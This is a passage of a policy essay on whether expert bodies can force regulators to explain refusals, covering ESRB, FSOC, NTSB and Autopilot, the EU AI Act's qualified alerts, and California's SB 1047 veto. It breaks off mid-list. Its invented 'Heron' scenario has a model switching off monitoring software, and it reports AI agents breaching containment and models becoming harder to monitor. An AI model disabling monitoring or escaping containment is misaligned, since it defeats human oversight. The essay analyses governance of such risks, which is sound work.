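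Six assessors, who did not grade their own authorities, reviewed the replies. The European Systemic Risk Board's *Compliance report* (2023) rated three countries fully compliant, two largely compliant and one partially compliant:

| Country | 2021 grade | 2023 grade | Recommended steps not taken by the 2023 assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Largely | Largely | None, though it used non-binding limits where the ESRB wanted binding ones |
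| Denmark | Largely | Partially | Two: tighter lending limits and larger down payments |
| Finland | Partially | Fully | One, which the assessors did not grade: binding limits tied to income |
| Luxembourg | Fully | Fully | One, adequately explained: temporary non-binding limits |
| Netherlands | Partially | Largely | One, inadequately explained: a lower cap on loans relative to a home's value |
| Sweden | Largely | Fully | One, adequately explained: tighter lending limits |

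The assessment covered 18 steps. According to the country chapters, the authorities acted on 12 and did not act on five, adequately explaining two of those inactions and failing to justify the other three. The assessors left out the remaining step, in Finland. The ESRB's summary instead counts 13 actions and four inactions.

Sweden gave the best explanation for a refusal. Its financial regulator had surveyed new mortgages and tested how borrowers would cope with higher interest rates and living costs. It found that about five per cent of new borrowers might run short of cash by the end of 2023 but that most had a comfortable margin, so it concluded that tighter limits were unnecessary. Critics could dispute the survey or the assumptions behind the test.

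Denmark first sent no answer about the steps it had not taken, and blamed the caretaker government that followed its general election on 1 November 2022, the day after the deadline. When the assessors gave it a last chance, it said that house prices were falling and that it had already adopted several safeguards. The assessors replied that prices had fallen only after the period under review, and that the safeguards dated from 2014 to 2018. If those safeguards had been enough, the ESRB would have had no reason to make its recommendation in 2019. Denmark's answer sounds reasonable without the dates, so a competent judge was useful for checking them.

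The Dutch government was more candid. Its coalition agreement ruled out a lower cap on mortgages because first-time buyers would find it harder to buy a home. The assessors found this reason inadequate because it did not address the danger to the financial system, and Dutch representatives did not dispute that conclusion. In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the Supreme Court made a similar objection to the agency's policy reasons, which were unrelated to whether greenhouse gases were dangerous. But the Dutch cabinet, unlike the EPA, was entitled to weigh housing against financial risk. Voters could learn from its answer that it was accepting some risk to the banks to help first-time buyers, and they could hold it accountable for that choice.

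### How the grades flatter

The Netherlands refused one of its three recommended steps without adequate reasons and was still rated "largely compliant". For each step, the content of the response counted for three-quarters of the score, and proportionality and reporting counted for an eighth each. On the mortgage cap, the step it refused, the Netherlands got nothing for content or proportionality but full marks for filing its report, so it scored 0.125. It scored 1 on each of the other two steps, which gives an average of about 0.71. On the scale the ESRB published in 2026, "largely compliant" covers scores from 0.65 to 0.89.

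The Dutch grade had also risen since 2021, although the cap had not changed. The final round added a step on taxes and housing supply, where the government had done a great deal. Finland could not impose binding limits tied to income because it had not changed its law to allow them. Under a different rule, the assessors gave that step no weight and rated Finland fully compliant on the rest.

A later case is harder to defend. In 2019 the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) asked authorities to share information about foreign banks' branches. Its *Summary Compliance Report* (2026) rated 28 of 31 authorities fully compliant and found that the other three had adequately explained their inaction. Yet only four authorities had taken part in any exchange of the kind the ESRB intended. An adequate explanation earns the same mark as full compliance, so an authority that had shared nothing could still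 get the top grade if it explained why and had signed a general cooperation agreement.

The ESRB had also asked the European Banking Authority, which coordinates the EU's bank supervisors, to write guidelines for these exchanges. In 2021 the ESRB said the lack of guidelines was one reason there had been so few exchanges. The banking authority later explained that it hadn't written the guidelines partly because exchanges were so rare. The ESRB accepted this explanation and rated the authority fully compliant.

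The authorities may well have been right. Most said they already had the information through ordinary supervision, and unnecessary guidelines would have wasted time. In that case the recommendation was largely redundant, and the ESRB should have withdrawn it rather than recorded a success. The assessors also asked every authority with a poor provisional grade for more information, and raised the grade every time. That is fair to the authorities, but the published grades partly reflect how well they answered follow-up questions.

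Authorities normally receive high grades for compliance. A&O Shearman's *European Systemic Risk Board Assessment of Implementation of its Recommendation on Guidance* (2024) reports that every authority was fully or largely compliant with a recommendation on the extra capital that banks build up in good times. Such grades do not distinguish well between a recommendation that changed an authority's plans and one that matched what the authority already planned to do.

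### The American council that has barely used its power

Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and the heads of the federal financial regulators hold most of the other votes. Under section 120 of the Act, the Council may recommend that a regulator impose stricter standards on a risky financial activity, after consulting the regulator and inviting public comment. The regulator must adopt the standards, or similar ones the Council accepts, or "explain in writing to the Council" within 90 days why it will not. The Council reports the outcome to Congress.

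The Council has started this procedure only once, over money market funds. These funds invest in short-term debt and traditionally let investors withdraw at a fixed price of one dollar a share. In September 2008, losses on Lehman Brothers' debt pushed one large fund's share value below a dollar, and investors rushed to withdraw from others. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, wanted stronger safeguards, but in August 2012 she shelved her proposal because three commissioners would not support it. Timothy Geithner, the Treasury Secretary, then urged the Council to use section 120 (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025), Schapiro herself reportedly asked for this, which would mean she was using the procedure to put pressure on her own colleagues.

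The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Proposed Recommendations Regarding Money Market Mutual Fund Reform* (November 2012) invited public comment on several options, including letting share prices float and making funds hold a cushion against losses. The SEC adopted its own rule in 2014, noting that it had considered the Council's proposal among other options. The Council never finalized its recommendation, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2023), a study by GAO, Congress's auditors. The 90-day deadline therefore never began to run, and no American regulator has yet had to explain itself under section 120.

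The episode still counts in the law's favour, because a commission that had refused to act in August 2012 adopted a rule two years later. But the Council's proposal was one influence among several, and the commission's membership had changed by then. The rule also proved too weak. When the pandemic began in March 2020, investors withdrew about 30 per cent of the money in one important class of funds within two weeks.

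The Council makes most of its recommendations in its annual report, and regulators don't have to answer the ones made there. GAO examined 164 of these, published between 2015 and 2022, in six areas of risk. Fifty-five per cent named nobody to carry them out, and only seven per cent gave a date. Nearly half the actions they called for were to assess, monitor, coordinate or consider something.

Council staff said that a recommendation names a specific agency when that agency is key to carrying it out, and that some risks are ongoing and don't suit deadlines. But the staff write the recommendations with the agencies that will receive them, and those agencies may already be doing what the report advises. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the reports help agencies coordinate but have not given them "a sense of urgency".

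The Council's response to rising interest rates in 2022 shows how little its recommendations can achieve. Its members and committees discussed the danger at 12 meetings between June 2022 and January 2023. In its 2022 annual report, the Council advised bank supervisors to ensure that banks managed the risk soundly and held enough cash and capital, which supervisors were already supposed to do. Three American banks failed between March and May 2023, when higher rates had reduced the value of long-term assets.

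If Dodd-Frank had been in force during the derivatives dispute of 1998, Brooksley Born could have demanded an answer without first winning a vote. To use section 120, she would have had to persuade a council chaired by the Treasury Secretary, who opposed her. But each voting member must also sign a yearly statement that the authorities are taking all reasonable steps to protect financial stability, or submit a statement of what else they should do. If a member reports a shortcoming, the Treasury Secretary must address it when testifying to Congress. This depends on Congress holding a hearing. Between 2011 and 2024, the House held ten hearings on the Council and the Senate held seven.

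### The Bank of England's committee

Britain's Financial Policy Committee has a stronger position. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, as amended in 2012, it can make recommendations to the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, or the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how firms treat customers. If the Committee invokes the duty to comply or explain, the regulator must follow the recommendation as soon as reasonably practicable or give the Committee its reasons for not doing so. The heads of both regulators sit on the Committee.

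In June 2014 the Committee recommended that loans of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income should make up no more than 15 per cent of a lender's new mortgages. Both regulators implemented this that October. In July 2025 the Committee recommended letting some lenders exceed 15 per cent as long as the market as a whole did not, and the regulators again complied. Neither regulator appears ever to have publicly refused such a recommendation outright.

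The duty to explain is not the main reason for this record. The Committee can issue directions, which the regulator must obey, on certain measures that Parliament has approved. In 2015, Parliament extended this power to limits on mortgages. A regulator that gave a weak excuse on a matter within that power could expect a direction.

The Committee can also succeed without either power. In 2022 a sudden fall in British government bond prices nearly caused a chain of forced sales by pension funds that had borrowed to invest. The following March the Committee recommended that the Pensions Regulator, which has no statutory duty to comply or explain, set a minimum level of resilience for these funds, and the regulator published guidance within weeks. A legal duty to answer adds little when an expert body has this much standing and the recipient broadly agrees with it. The duty matters more when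 the recipient disagrees, as happened with American road safety.

### Autopilot and the crash investigators

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents but cannot regulate anyone. When it sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, section 1135 of title 49 of the US Code requires the Secretary to reply in writing within 90 days. The Secretary must state whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all. A full or partial refusal must include detailed reasons, and an acceptance must include a proposed timetable. The NTSB publishes its recommendations and the replies, and rates each reply as acceptable or unacceptable.

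On 7 May 2016 Joshua Brown died near Williston, Florida, when his Tesla Model S hit a lorry turning across the highway. He was using Autopilot, a "Level 2" automation system that steers the car and controls its speed but relies on the driver to keep watching the road. Tesla had designed Autopilot for roads without crossing traffic, but Brown was able to use it on this one. He had used it for 37 minutes of the journey, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

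In September 2017 the NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the part of the department that regulates cars, to develop a way to verify that manufacturers restrict Level 2 systems to the conditions the systems were designed for. NHTSA replied that it had no plans to do so, but that it would monitor the technology and use its powers over safety defects if a problem emerged. The NTSB rated this an unacceptable response.

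NHTSA had an arguable case. Its own investigation of the Williston crash had closed in January 2017 without finding a defect, and a fixed test might not have suited a technology that was changing quickly. But an agency that relies on its power to act on defects generally needs a pattern of crashes before it acts, whereas the NTSB wanted to prevent those crashes.

On 1 March 2019 Jeremy Banner died in a crash very similar to Brown's when his Tesla Model 3, also on Autopilot, hit a lorry crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida. The NTSB's 2020 report on the crash listed NHTSA's failure to develop the verification method among the contributing factors. NHTSA's refusal was already on record before the crash, so the NTSB, unlike the SEC's inspector general after the Madoff fraud, did not have to work out what the regulator had known or intended.

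In February 2020 the NTSB made further recommendations after a third death. Walter Huang's Model X had steered into a concrete barrier in Mountain View, California, in March 2018, probably while he was playing a game on his phone. The NTSB asked NHTSA to determine whether Autopilot's limits and drivers' foreseeable misuse of it created an unreasonable risk. It also asked NHTSA to help develop standards for systems that check whether the driver is paying attention, and then to require such systems in all new Level 2 cars.

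NHTSA opened a defect investigation into Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of crashes in which Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that added more driver warnings, although it did not accept the agency's analysis. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot had apparently played a part. It concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers were too weak for what the software let them do. It also opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, partly because drivers could easily undo some of the changes.

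These findings largely support what the NTSB had been telling NHTSA since 2017. The recommendations may not have caused the investigation, since the crashes into emergency vehicles might have prompted it anyway. NHTSA had made even less progress on general rules. At the start of 2026 it still had no federal standard for monitoring drivers in Level 2 cars and no method for verifying that manufacturers restrict where people can use the software. In 2024 the NTSB also began investigating fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, a Ford system similar to Tesla's.

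Tesla's conduct shows what can happen without a duty to reply. In 2017 the NTSB also asked six carmakers to restrict their systems and monitor drivers better. Five answered, but Tesla had still not sent a formal response in October 2021, when NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy complained in a letter to Elon Musk. NHTSA did have to reply to the NTSB, but its reply did not make the cars safer.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles had more success on a narrower point because it can suspend a company's licence to sell cars. In December 2025 it ruled that the name Autopilot misled buyers and gave Tesla a limited time to correct this. Tesla stopped using the name in its Californian marketing early in 2026.

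### Independence and agreement

Dierick, in an article on the ESRB's work on housing, attributes the high rate of compliance with its recommendations to its membership, the possibility of publication, and the duty to act or explain. The membership could also weaken the recommendations, because a central bank governor who helps to write one will probably support it at home but may first make sure that it asks for nothing awkward. The vague language in the American council's annual reports fits this explanation, although the auditors did not compare drafts and so could not show that any agency had weakened a recommendation.

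No department that the NTSB addresses has a seat on it, so it can recommend things they do not want to do. The NTSB has long said that recipients adopt more than 80 per cent of its recommendations, which is impressive for a body that cannot compel anyone. The refusals are more revealing, because its request to NHTSA was specific enough for everyone to see that the agency had turned it down. An expert body that negotiated its wording with NHTSA might have asked it to "continue monitoring" driver assistance, received an acceptable reply and achieved nothing. A legislature that wants to know whether an act-or-explain duty is working should therefore look at the refusals as well as the adoption rate, and ask how many recommendations required the recipient to change course.

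The deadlines also need improvement. Agencies have only ninety days to answer a recommendation, but the American statutes set no date by which an agency that refuses must reconsider. In its 2017 answer, NHTSA promised to act if a problem emerged, a condition that someone could have checked later. A better law would make an agency that refuses say what evidence would change its mind, and let the expert body demand a new answer when that evidence appears. The NTSB could then have demanded a new answer from NHTSA after the Delray Beach crash, about 18 months after the original recommendation.

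## The EU AI Act: what happens when experts raise an alert

The AI Act's scientific panel can formally warn the AI Office about a general-purpose model by sending a qualified alert. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on these models, then has two weeks to decide what to do. If it decides to do nothing, it can close the alert without giving the panel or anyone else a reason. By contrast, the US Department of Transportation had to answer in writing when the NTSB asked for limits on driver-assistance software.

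### The panel and the AI Office

Sixty experts joined the panel on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Commission says most of them work in universities. The members include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland is the chair. Members serve renewable two-year terms and may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

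The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the detailed rules for the panel. It protects the panel from AI companies better than from the AI Office, which runs the panel's secretariat jointly with the Commission's research centre. The panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt rules of procedure. The Commission chooses which members work on each task and pays them only for tasks the AI Office has requested. Members may start preparing an alert whenever they like, but apparently without pay.

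The AI Office has no vote on the panel, so it cannot soften a warning addressed to it, as the central bank governors on the European Systemic Risk Board can. The panel can therefore send an alert that the AI Office would rather not receive.

### An invented alert, step by step

Under *Article 90* of the AI Act, the panel may send an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". It may also send one when it suspects that a model belongs in the Act's strictest category, for models with systemic risk, whose providers must assess and reduce the dangers and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* that this threshold is quickly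 going out of date because smaller models are becoming more capable. Experts can use an alert to point out a powerful model that falls below the threshold.

Suppose a company sells a model called Heron in Europe. Heron and the events below are imaginary, but the rules are real.

1. **Monday 11 January 2027.** University researchers report that Heron switched off monitoring software in 12 of 200 long coding tasks. Several panel members begin drafting an alert.
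2. **Monday 1 February.** The panel votes. Thirty-three members support the alert, 15 oppose it and 12 do not vote. The regulation requires a majority of all the members, which is 31 of 60, so the alert passes. If 30 had voted for it and nobody against, it would have failed.
3. **Tuesday 2 February.** The panel sends the alert through a secure online system. The alert names a contact at the company, describes the facts and gives the panel's reasons. The AI Office has until 16 February to deal with it.
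4. **Friday 12 February.** The AI Office asks for the full records of the 200 tasks. The regulation now treats the alert as incomplete, so the deadline of 16 February no longer applies.
5. **Monday 1 March.** The panel supplies the records, and a new period of two weeks begins.
6. **Monday 15 March.** The AI Office must decide whether to use its enforcement powers. If it decides not to, it "shall close the qualified alert".

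A single request for information has extended the two-week deadline to almost six weeks. The regulation sets no limit on how many such requests the AI Office can make, so an official who wanted to avoid a decision could keep asking. The procedure would still be fast compared with American petitions, which agencies have left unanswered for more than a decade. The non-profit Future of Life Institute's guide to the Act, artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the deadline as one of the main attractions of qualified alerts.

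If the AI Office decides to act on the alert, it can choose among three kinds of measure:

- **Article 91:** The Commission asks the company for documents or other information.
- **Article 92:** The Commission evaluates the model, or appoints independent experts to do so.
- **Article 93:** The Commission tells the company to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

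A company that disobeys risks a fine of up to three per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out procedures for evaluations and fines, lets the European Commission act faster in an emergency by temporarily keeping a model off the market if the company appears to have broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage.

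The AI Office must inform the AI Board, where national governments are represented, before it takes any of these measures. The panel's secretariat then appoints three panel members to advise on them. Some of these measures are much stronger than others. If the AI Office only sent Heron's maker a short list of questions under Article 91, that would count as acting on the alert under Article 19, even if the office did nothing with the answers.

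The AI Office could also close an alert for several reasons, and nobody could tell which one applied without an explanation. It may think the panel is wrong, that the company has already fixed the problem, or that other work is more urgent. It might even agree with the panel. If the panel says that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category, the Commission can put it there under Article 52. But Article 19 mentions only measures under Articles 91 to 93, so on a literal reading the AI Office would have to close the alert even though it had succeeded.

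### Where the regulation requires reasons

The regulation does require the AI Office to explain some less important decisions. A panel member who is leading a task can ask the office to obtain information from a company if at least a third of the panel agrees. If the office refuses, Article 16(3) requires it to notify the panel, "stating the reasons for refusal". Article 14(5) gives national authorities the same right when they ask for the panel's help with their own investigations. Article 92 of the AI Act similarly requires the European Commission to give companies its reasons when it requests access to a model.

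| Decision | Who must receive reasons |
|---|---|
| Refusing to obtain information for the panel | The panel |
| Refusing to lend the panel's help to a national authority | The authority |
| Requesting access to a company's model | The company |
| Closing a qualified alert | Nobody |

The AI Office must also report regularly to the AI Board on the panel's information requests and what it decided about them. It has no such duty for closed alerts. National governments might therefore never learn that the panel had warned about Heron.

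Part of Article 19 seems to be copied from Article 16. Both articles set a two-week limit and let the AI Office ask "the requesting member" for more information "to substantiate the request". That wording makes sense in Article 16, where one member makes a request on the panel's behalf, but makes little sense in Article 19, where a majority of the panel issues an alert rather than a request. The drafters therefore seem to have copied the deadline from Article 16 without its duty to give reasons. The omission may have been an oversight, but a court would probably treat it as deliberate because the regulation explicitly requires reasons elsewhere.

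One possible justification for the difference is that a member who asks for information wants something definite, which the AI Office can refuse. An alert must contain facts and reasons but need not ask for anything in particular, so closing it arguably refuses nothing. The panel can weaken this argument by asking for a specific measure in the alert, because Article 90 allows it to add any information it considers relevant. In the Heron case, it could ask the Commission to test whether the model still switches off monitoring software. If the AI Office then closed the alert, everyone on the panel would know which request the Office had refused.

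The Act's preamble appears to commit the Commission to more than Article 90 does. It describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations" (SpringLex edition, 2024), but Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. EU courts use preambles to interpret unclear provisions but do not let them override clear ones. The word "may" is clear enough that the preamble does not oblige the Commission to act.

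### Would the public see the alert?

Article 12 of the regulation on the panel requires the secretariat to publish "opinions or recommendations" that the panel gives when carrying out its tasks under Article 68(3) of the Act. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that these tasks include warning the AI Office about risks. Most people would also call an alert an opinion, because it is a reasoned statement of what the experts believe.

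But the regulation never uses that word for alerts. It gives them their own chapter and secure channel, and its rule on hearings lists Article 90 separately from Article 68(3), as if alerts were a different kind of work. Article 12 is probably better read as covering alerts, because its purpose is to make the panel's work transparent, but the AI Office could reasonably argue otherwise.

Even on that reading, the secretariat may withhold an alert if publishing it would disclose confidential business information, trade secrets or "strategic interests of the Union". The exceptions for business information would cover most of what a company tells the Commission about how it built and secured its model, but little of the Heron alert, which relies on published research. The exception for strategic interests is much vaguer, and the regulation does not define it. It could reasonably cover a weakness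 that hostile states might exploit, but an official might also try to use it to withhold an alert that would complicate trade talks with the United States. Article 12 does not specify whether the secretariat must publish the rest of an alert when only part of it is sensitive.

Publishing the alert also would not tell the public why the AI Office closed it. Article 12 does not cover the Office's reasons because they are not an opinion of the panel.

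The panel can also put a concern on the public record through a hearing. The chair may ask the secretariat to organise one if at least three members want to gather evidence from outside groups. Article 12 requires the secretariat to publish the hearing's participants and conclusions, with no exceptions. A hearing about Heron before the vote would show outsiders that the panel was worried. Members have less freedom to make their concerns public after a closure, because they have signed confidentiality declarations and the Commission can dismiss an expert who reveals protected information.

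### Whether other EU law fills the gap

Article 296 TFEU requires reasons for legal acts, but closing an alert may not count as one, even though Article 19 calls it a "decision". EU courts generally look for a binding effect on someone's legal position, and a closure neither changes the company's position nor deprives the panel of anything it had a right to. The rule from the virginiamycin case, that an institution must give specific reasons for disregarding expert advice, may not help either, because the court there was reviewing a ban, which did have a binding effect. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also obliges the administration to give reasons for its decisions, but as part of each person's right to fair handling of their own affairs, and the danger from an AI model usually concerns the public as a whole.

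A second possibility is an action for failure to act under Article 265 TFEU. Its main limit comes from *Star Fruit v Commission* (1989). In April 1987 a Brussels banana importer asked the Commission to take France to court over its restrictions on banana imports. The Commission replied that it would adopt the necessary measures, a reply France later described as a mere holding letter, according to lagen.nu's *Report for the Hearing delivered in Case 247/87* (1989). The importer sued the Commission that August. The Court of Justice dismissed the case because the Commission had discretion over whether to begin proceedings against a member state, so private parties had no right to demand that it take a particular position.

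Later judgments repeated the point. In *Dumez* (reproduced on BAILII), the EU's lower court held that an institution fails to act only if it takes no decision and defines no position. An institution does not fail to act by choosing a measure the complainant dislikes, or by doing nothing when the law imposed no duty to act.

Complainants have done better in competition law. The betting company Ladbroke complained that other firms had broken two competition rules, and the Commission investigated under only one of them. In the judgment on BAILII, the court allowed Ladbroke to sue over the Commission's silence on the other, although the Commission was free to decide how much priority the complaint deserved. Unlike the banana importer, complainants in competition law had a formal role, including a right to hear why the Commission intended to reject their complaint.

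A qualified alert falls somewhere between these cases. The Commission has discretion over enforcement, as it did in *Star Fruit*. But Article 19 provides that the AI Office "shall evaluate" the alert and make a decision within two weeks, which looks like a duty to reach some decision. If the AI Office ignored an alert altogether, a court might well find that it had failed to act.

That would not produce an explanation. Suppose the AI Office misses its deadline of 15 March in the Heron case, and a national government finds out. On 24 March the government formally calls on the Commission to act, which gives the Commission until 24 May to define its position. The Commission closes the alert without comment on 21 May, so the government has nothing to sue over. A ruling published on Lexploria, a legal research site, confirms that a case also loses its purpose if the institution acts after the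 lawsuit starts but before judgment.

Governments and EU institutions such as the Parliament have the best chance in court, because they can sue under Article 265 without showing a personal interest. But the AI Office has no duty to inform them. A private party must show that the missing act would have been addressed to it, or would have concerned it directly and individually, which few people worried about Heron could do. The panel is an advisory group, and its rules give it no right to go to court.

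Anyone living in the EU can also ask for the documents. Under the EU's access law, Regulation 1049/2001, silence counts as a refusal once the applicant has asked the institution to reconsider, and the applicant can then go to court or complain to the European Ombudsman (quoted by lagen.nu). But the exceptions are wide. The Commission can withhold documents to protect commercial interests or investigations, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. LexisNexis' *EU law weekly* (2026) reports that the General Court upheld the Commission's refusal to release files about its decisions under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. The access law also covers only existing documents, so if the AI Office never wrote down why it closed the Heron alert, it would have no record of its reasons to release.

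The Ombudsman investigates poor administration and has been less willing than the court to accept secrecy. On 7 May 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, criticised the Commission for relying on a "general presumption of non-disclosure" when it withheld a report on how the social network X complied with EU rules (Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*). She could plausibly treat an unexplained closure as poor administration too. But her findings are not binding, and the Commission had already declined to follow her recommendation about X. A complaint to her is probably the most useful of these routes because she can ask for reasons even where no legal act exists, but it works only for someone who knows that the panel sent an alert.

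### Secrecy and what the AI Office could still explain

There are good arguments for keeping alerts confidential. An alert may contain design details that a company keeps from its competitors, or describe a way of getting past safeguards that still works. The panel needs only a reason to suspect a danger, so publishing an alert could do a company a lot of harm before anyone had checked the suspicion. A company facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, but the rules on alerts give a company no chance to respond before the AI Office decides. If every alert became public, panel members might also hesitate to vote for one on the early evidence that makes a warning useful.

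These arguments support withholding all or part of the alert from the public, but they do little to justify withholding the AI Office's reasons from the panel. Its members wrote the alert, have promised to keep secrets, and already receive reasons when the AI Office refuses to get information for them. If some evidence is too sensitive for all 60 members, the AI Office could give its full reasons to three of them, as it does with documents it obtains from companies for the panel. The experts would then have a chance to spot a mistake, which Markopolos never had when the SEC closed its inquiry into Madoff.

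The AI Board should also receive the reasons. Governments could then ask about them, and governments are the parties best placed to sue. The AI Office could share the reasons in confidence, as the European Systemic Risk Board does when it tells the European Parliament about an inadequate response.

The public could get a redacted summary, delayed if a weakness needed fixing first. For Heron it might read: "The panel suspected that a model could switch off monitoring software. The provider has changed the model, and the fault did not recur in 2,000 tests." This reveals nothing about how Heron works, but outside experts could ask who ran the tests and whether the model could tell that it was being tested. Leaving out the company's name would protect it only partly, because few companies make frontier models and readers would often guess which one it was.

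The Commission has a procedure for separating secrets from the rest of a file. In proceedings that may lead to a fine, it can require a company to identify each secret, justify the claim and supply a version with the secrets removed. If the company does not cooperate, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also disclose a secret when it decides that an overriding interest requires this, after giving the company a week to object and answering any objection with a reasoned decision. The procedure does not apply to alerts, but a similar one would work for them.

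Two weeks is not long to write a summary, so the AI Office could give the panel a few sentences when it closes an alert and publish the summary a month or two later. The American agencies' experience shows that the bigger danger is a stock phrase such as "no further action is warranted at this stage". A useful rule would require the AI Office to say whether it disputed the panel's facts, thought the risk was acceptable, believed the Act did not apply or had more urgent work.

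The Commission could make these changes without asking the Parliament to amend the Act, because it wrote the implementing regulation. But it would need the opinion of a committee of national officials. The smallest change would be to copy the phrase about reasons from Article 16 into Article 19.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Later that month it asked more than 30 AI companies about their safety and security measures, according to *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dunya News. Over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computer systems during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information,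 according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relies on a Euronews report.

On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, attended a special meeting of the panel. The panel discussed loss of control over models, how well people can monitor them, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. It then contributed questions to the Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission asked the two companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

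The panel met again on 23 November, in person for the first time. The AI Office briefed members on its enforcement work, and they discussed the panel's priorities on subjects including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Members could also propose their own topics.

So far the panel has had some influence without an alert. Within months of its appointment, it helped shape formal questions to two of the leading AI companies, and a request for information is also the most likely first result of a successful alert. Informal cooperation is quicker than collecting 31 votes, but it depends on the panel and the AI Office agreeing about what deserves attention, and outsiders cannot see which of the panel's questions the Office left out.

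The Commission's account of the November meeting mentions no qualified alert. The panel may still have sent one, because the AI Office could have closed it without announcing anything. The Commission could settle the matter by publishing a yearly count of alerts and closures, which would reveal no trade secrets.

Critics think enforcement is too slow. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, said it was "not on the level" he wanted (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). In November several research and campaign groups, with two members of the Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market. They also wanted the EU to gain the ability to check what companies say about themselves.

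Staffing is part of the problem. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that about 40 of the office's 140 employees work on AI safety. They must oversee dozens of companies, so they will sometimes have to put off acting on a reasonable warning. The EPA gave much the same reason for not considering coal mines, but it still explained its decision in about five pages.

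The dispute over the Act's scope may matter more for future alerts. The Act generally exempts testing that a company does before it releases a model, and some lawyers told Euronews that the Act therefore does not cover the summer's incidents, Constantin reports. Virkkunen maintains that the Act covers a model's entire life. If the panel warned about an unreleased model and the AI Office closed the alert, the Office might have concluded either that the model was safe or that it had no power to act. Experts could challenge a mistaken finding of safety with better evidence, but only a court or the legislature could remedy a lack of power. Article 19 does not require the Office to tell anyone which conclusion it reached.

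## Frontier AI in the United States: California's veto and the federal executive

The EU's AI Office can close an expert alert without explaining why. In the United States, the clearest written reasons for declining to regulate frontier AI came from California's governor. Under the California Constitution, a governor who vetoes a bill returns it "with any objections" to the house where it began, which must enter the objections in its journal and reconsider the bill. The word "any" arguably lets a governor give none, but governors normally write a message. Courts do not examine whether the objections are sound. Legislators can override a veto by a two-thirds vote of each house, but they have not done so since about 1980, so the message matters mostly as a guide to what the governor might sign next time.

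### What SB 1047 required

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have applied to AI models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Its computing threshold was ten times the one in the EU's AI Act, and few if any models had reached it when the legislature passed the bill in August 2024. Developers would have had to write a safety plan and send it to the state attorney general, who could have sued them if their models caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). They would also have had to be able to shut down any model they controlled.

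The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. It would also have required yearly outside audits from 2026 and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, protected employees who reported dangers, and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee the rules.

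Experts disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, supported it, as did Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, opposed it, along with the prominent AI researchers Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li. Li argued that it would harm American innovation, and Fortune (2024) noted that her own AI start-up had raised $230 million. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom therefore could not have followed every expert's advice, but he could have said which experts he found persuasive.

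### The reasons in the veto message

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he made four main objections:

- **Size:** The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised ones might turn out to be just as dangerous, so the public could get a "false sense of security".
- **Use:** The bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. It applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large model performed them.
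- **Evidence:** Any rules should rest on "empirical evidence and science", including an analysis of how AI capabilities were developing.
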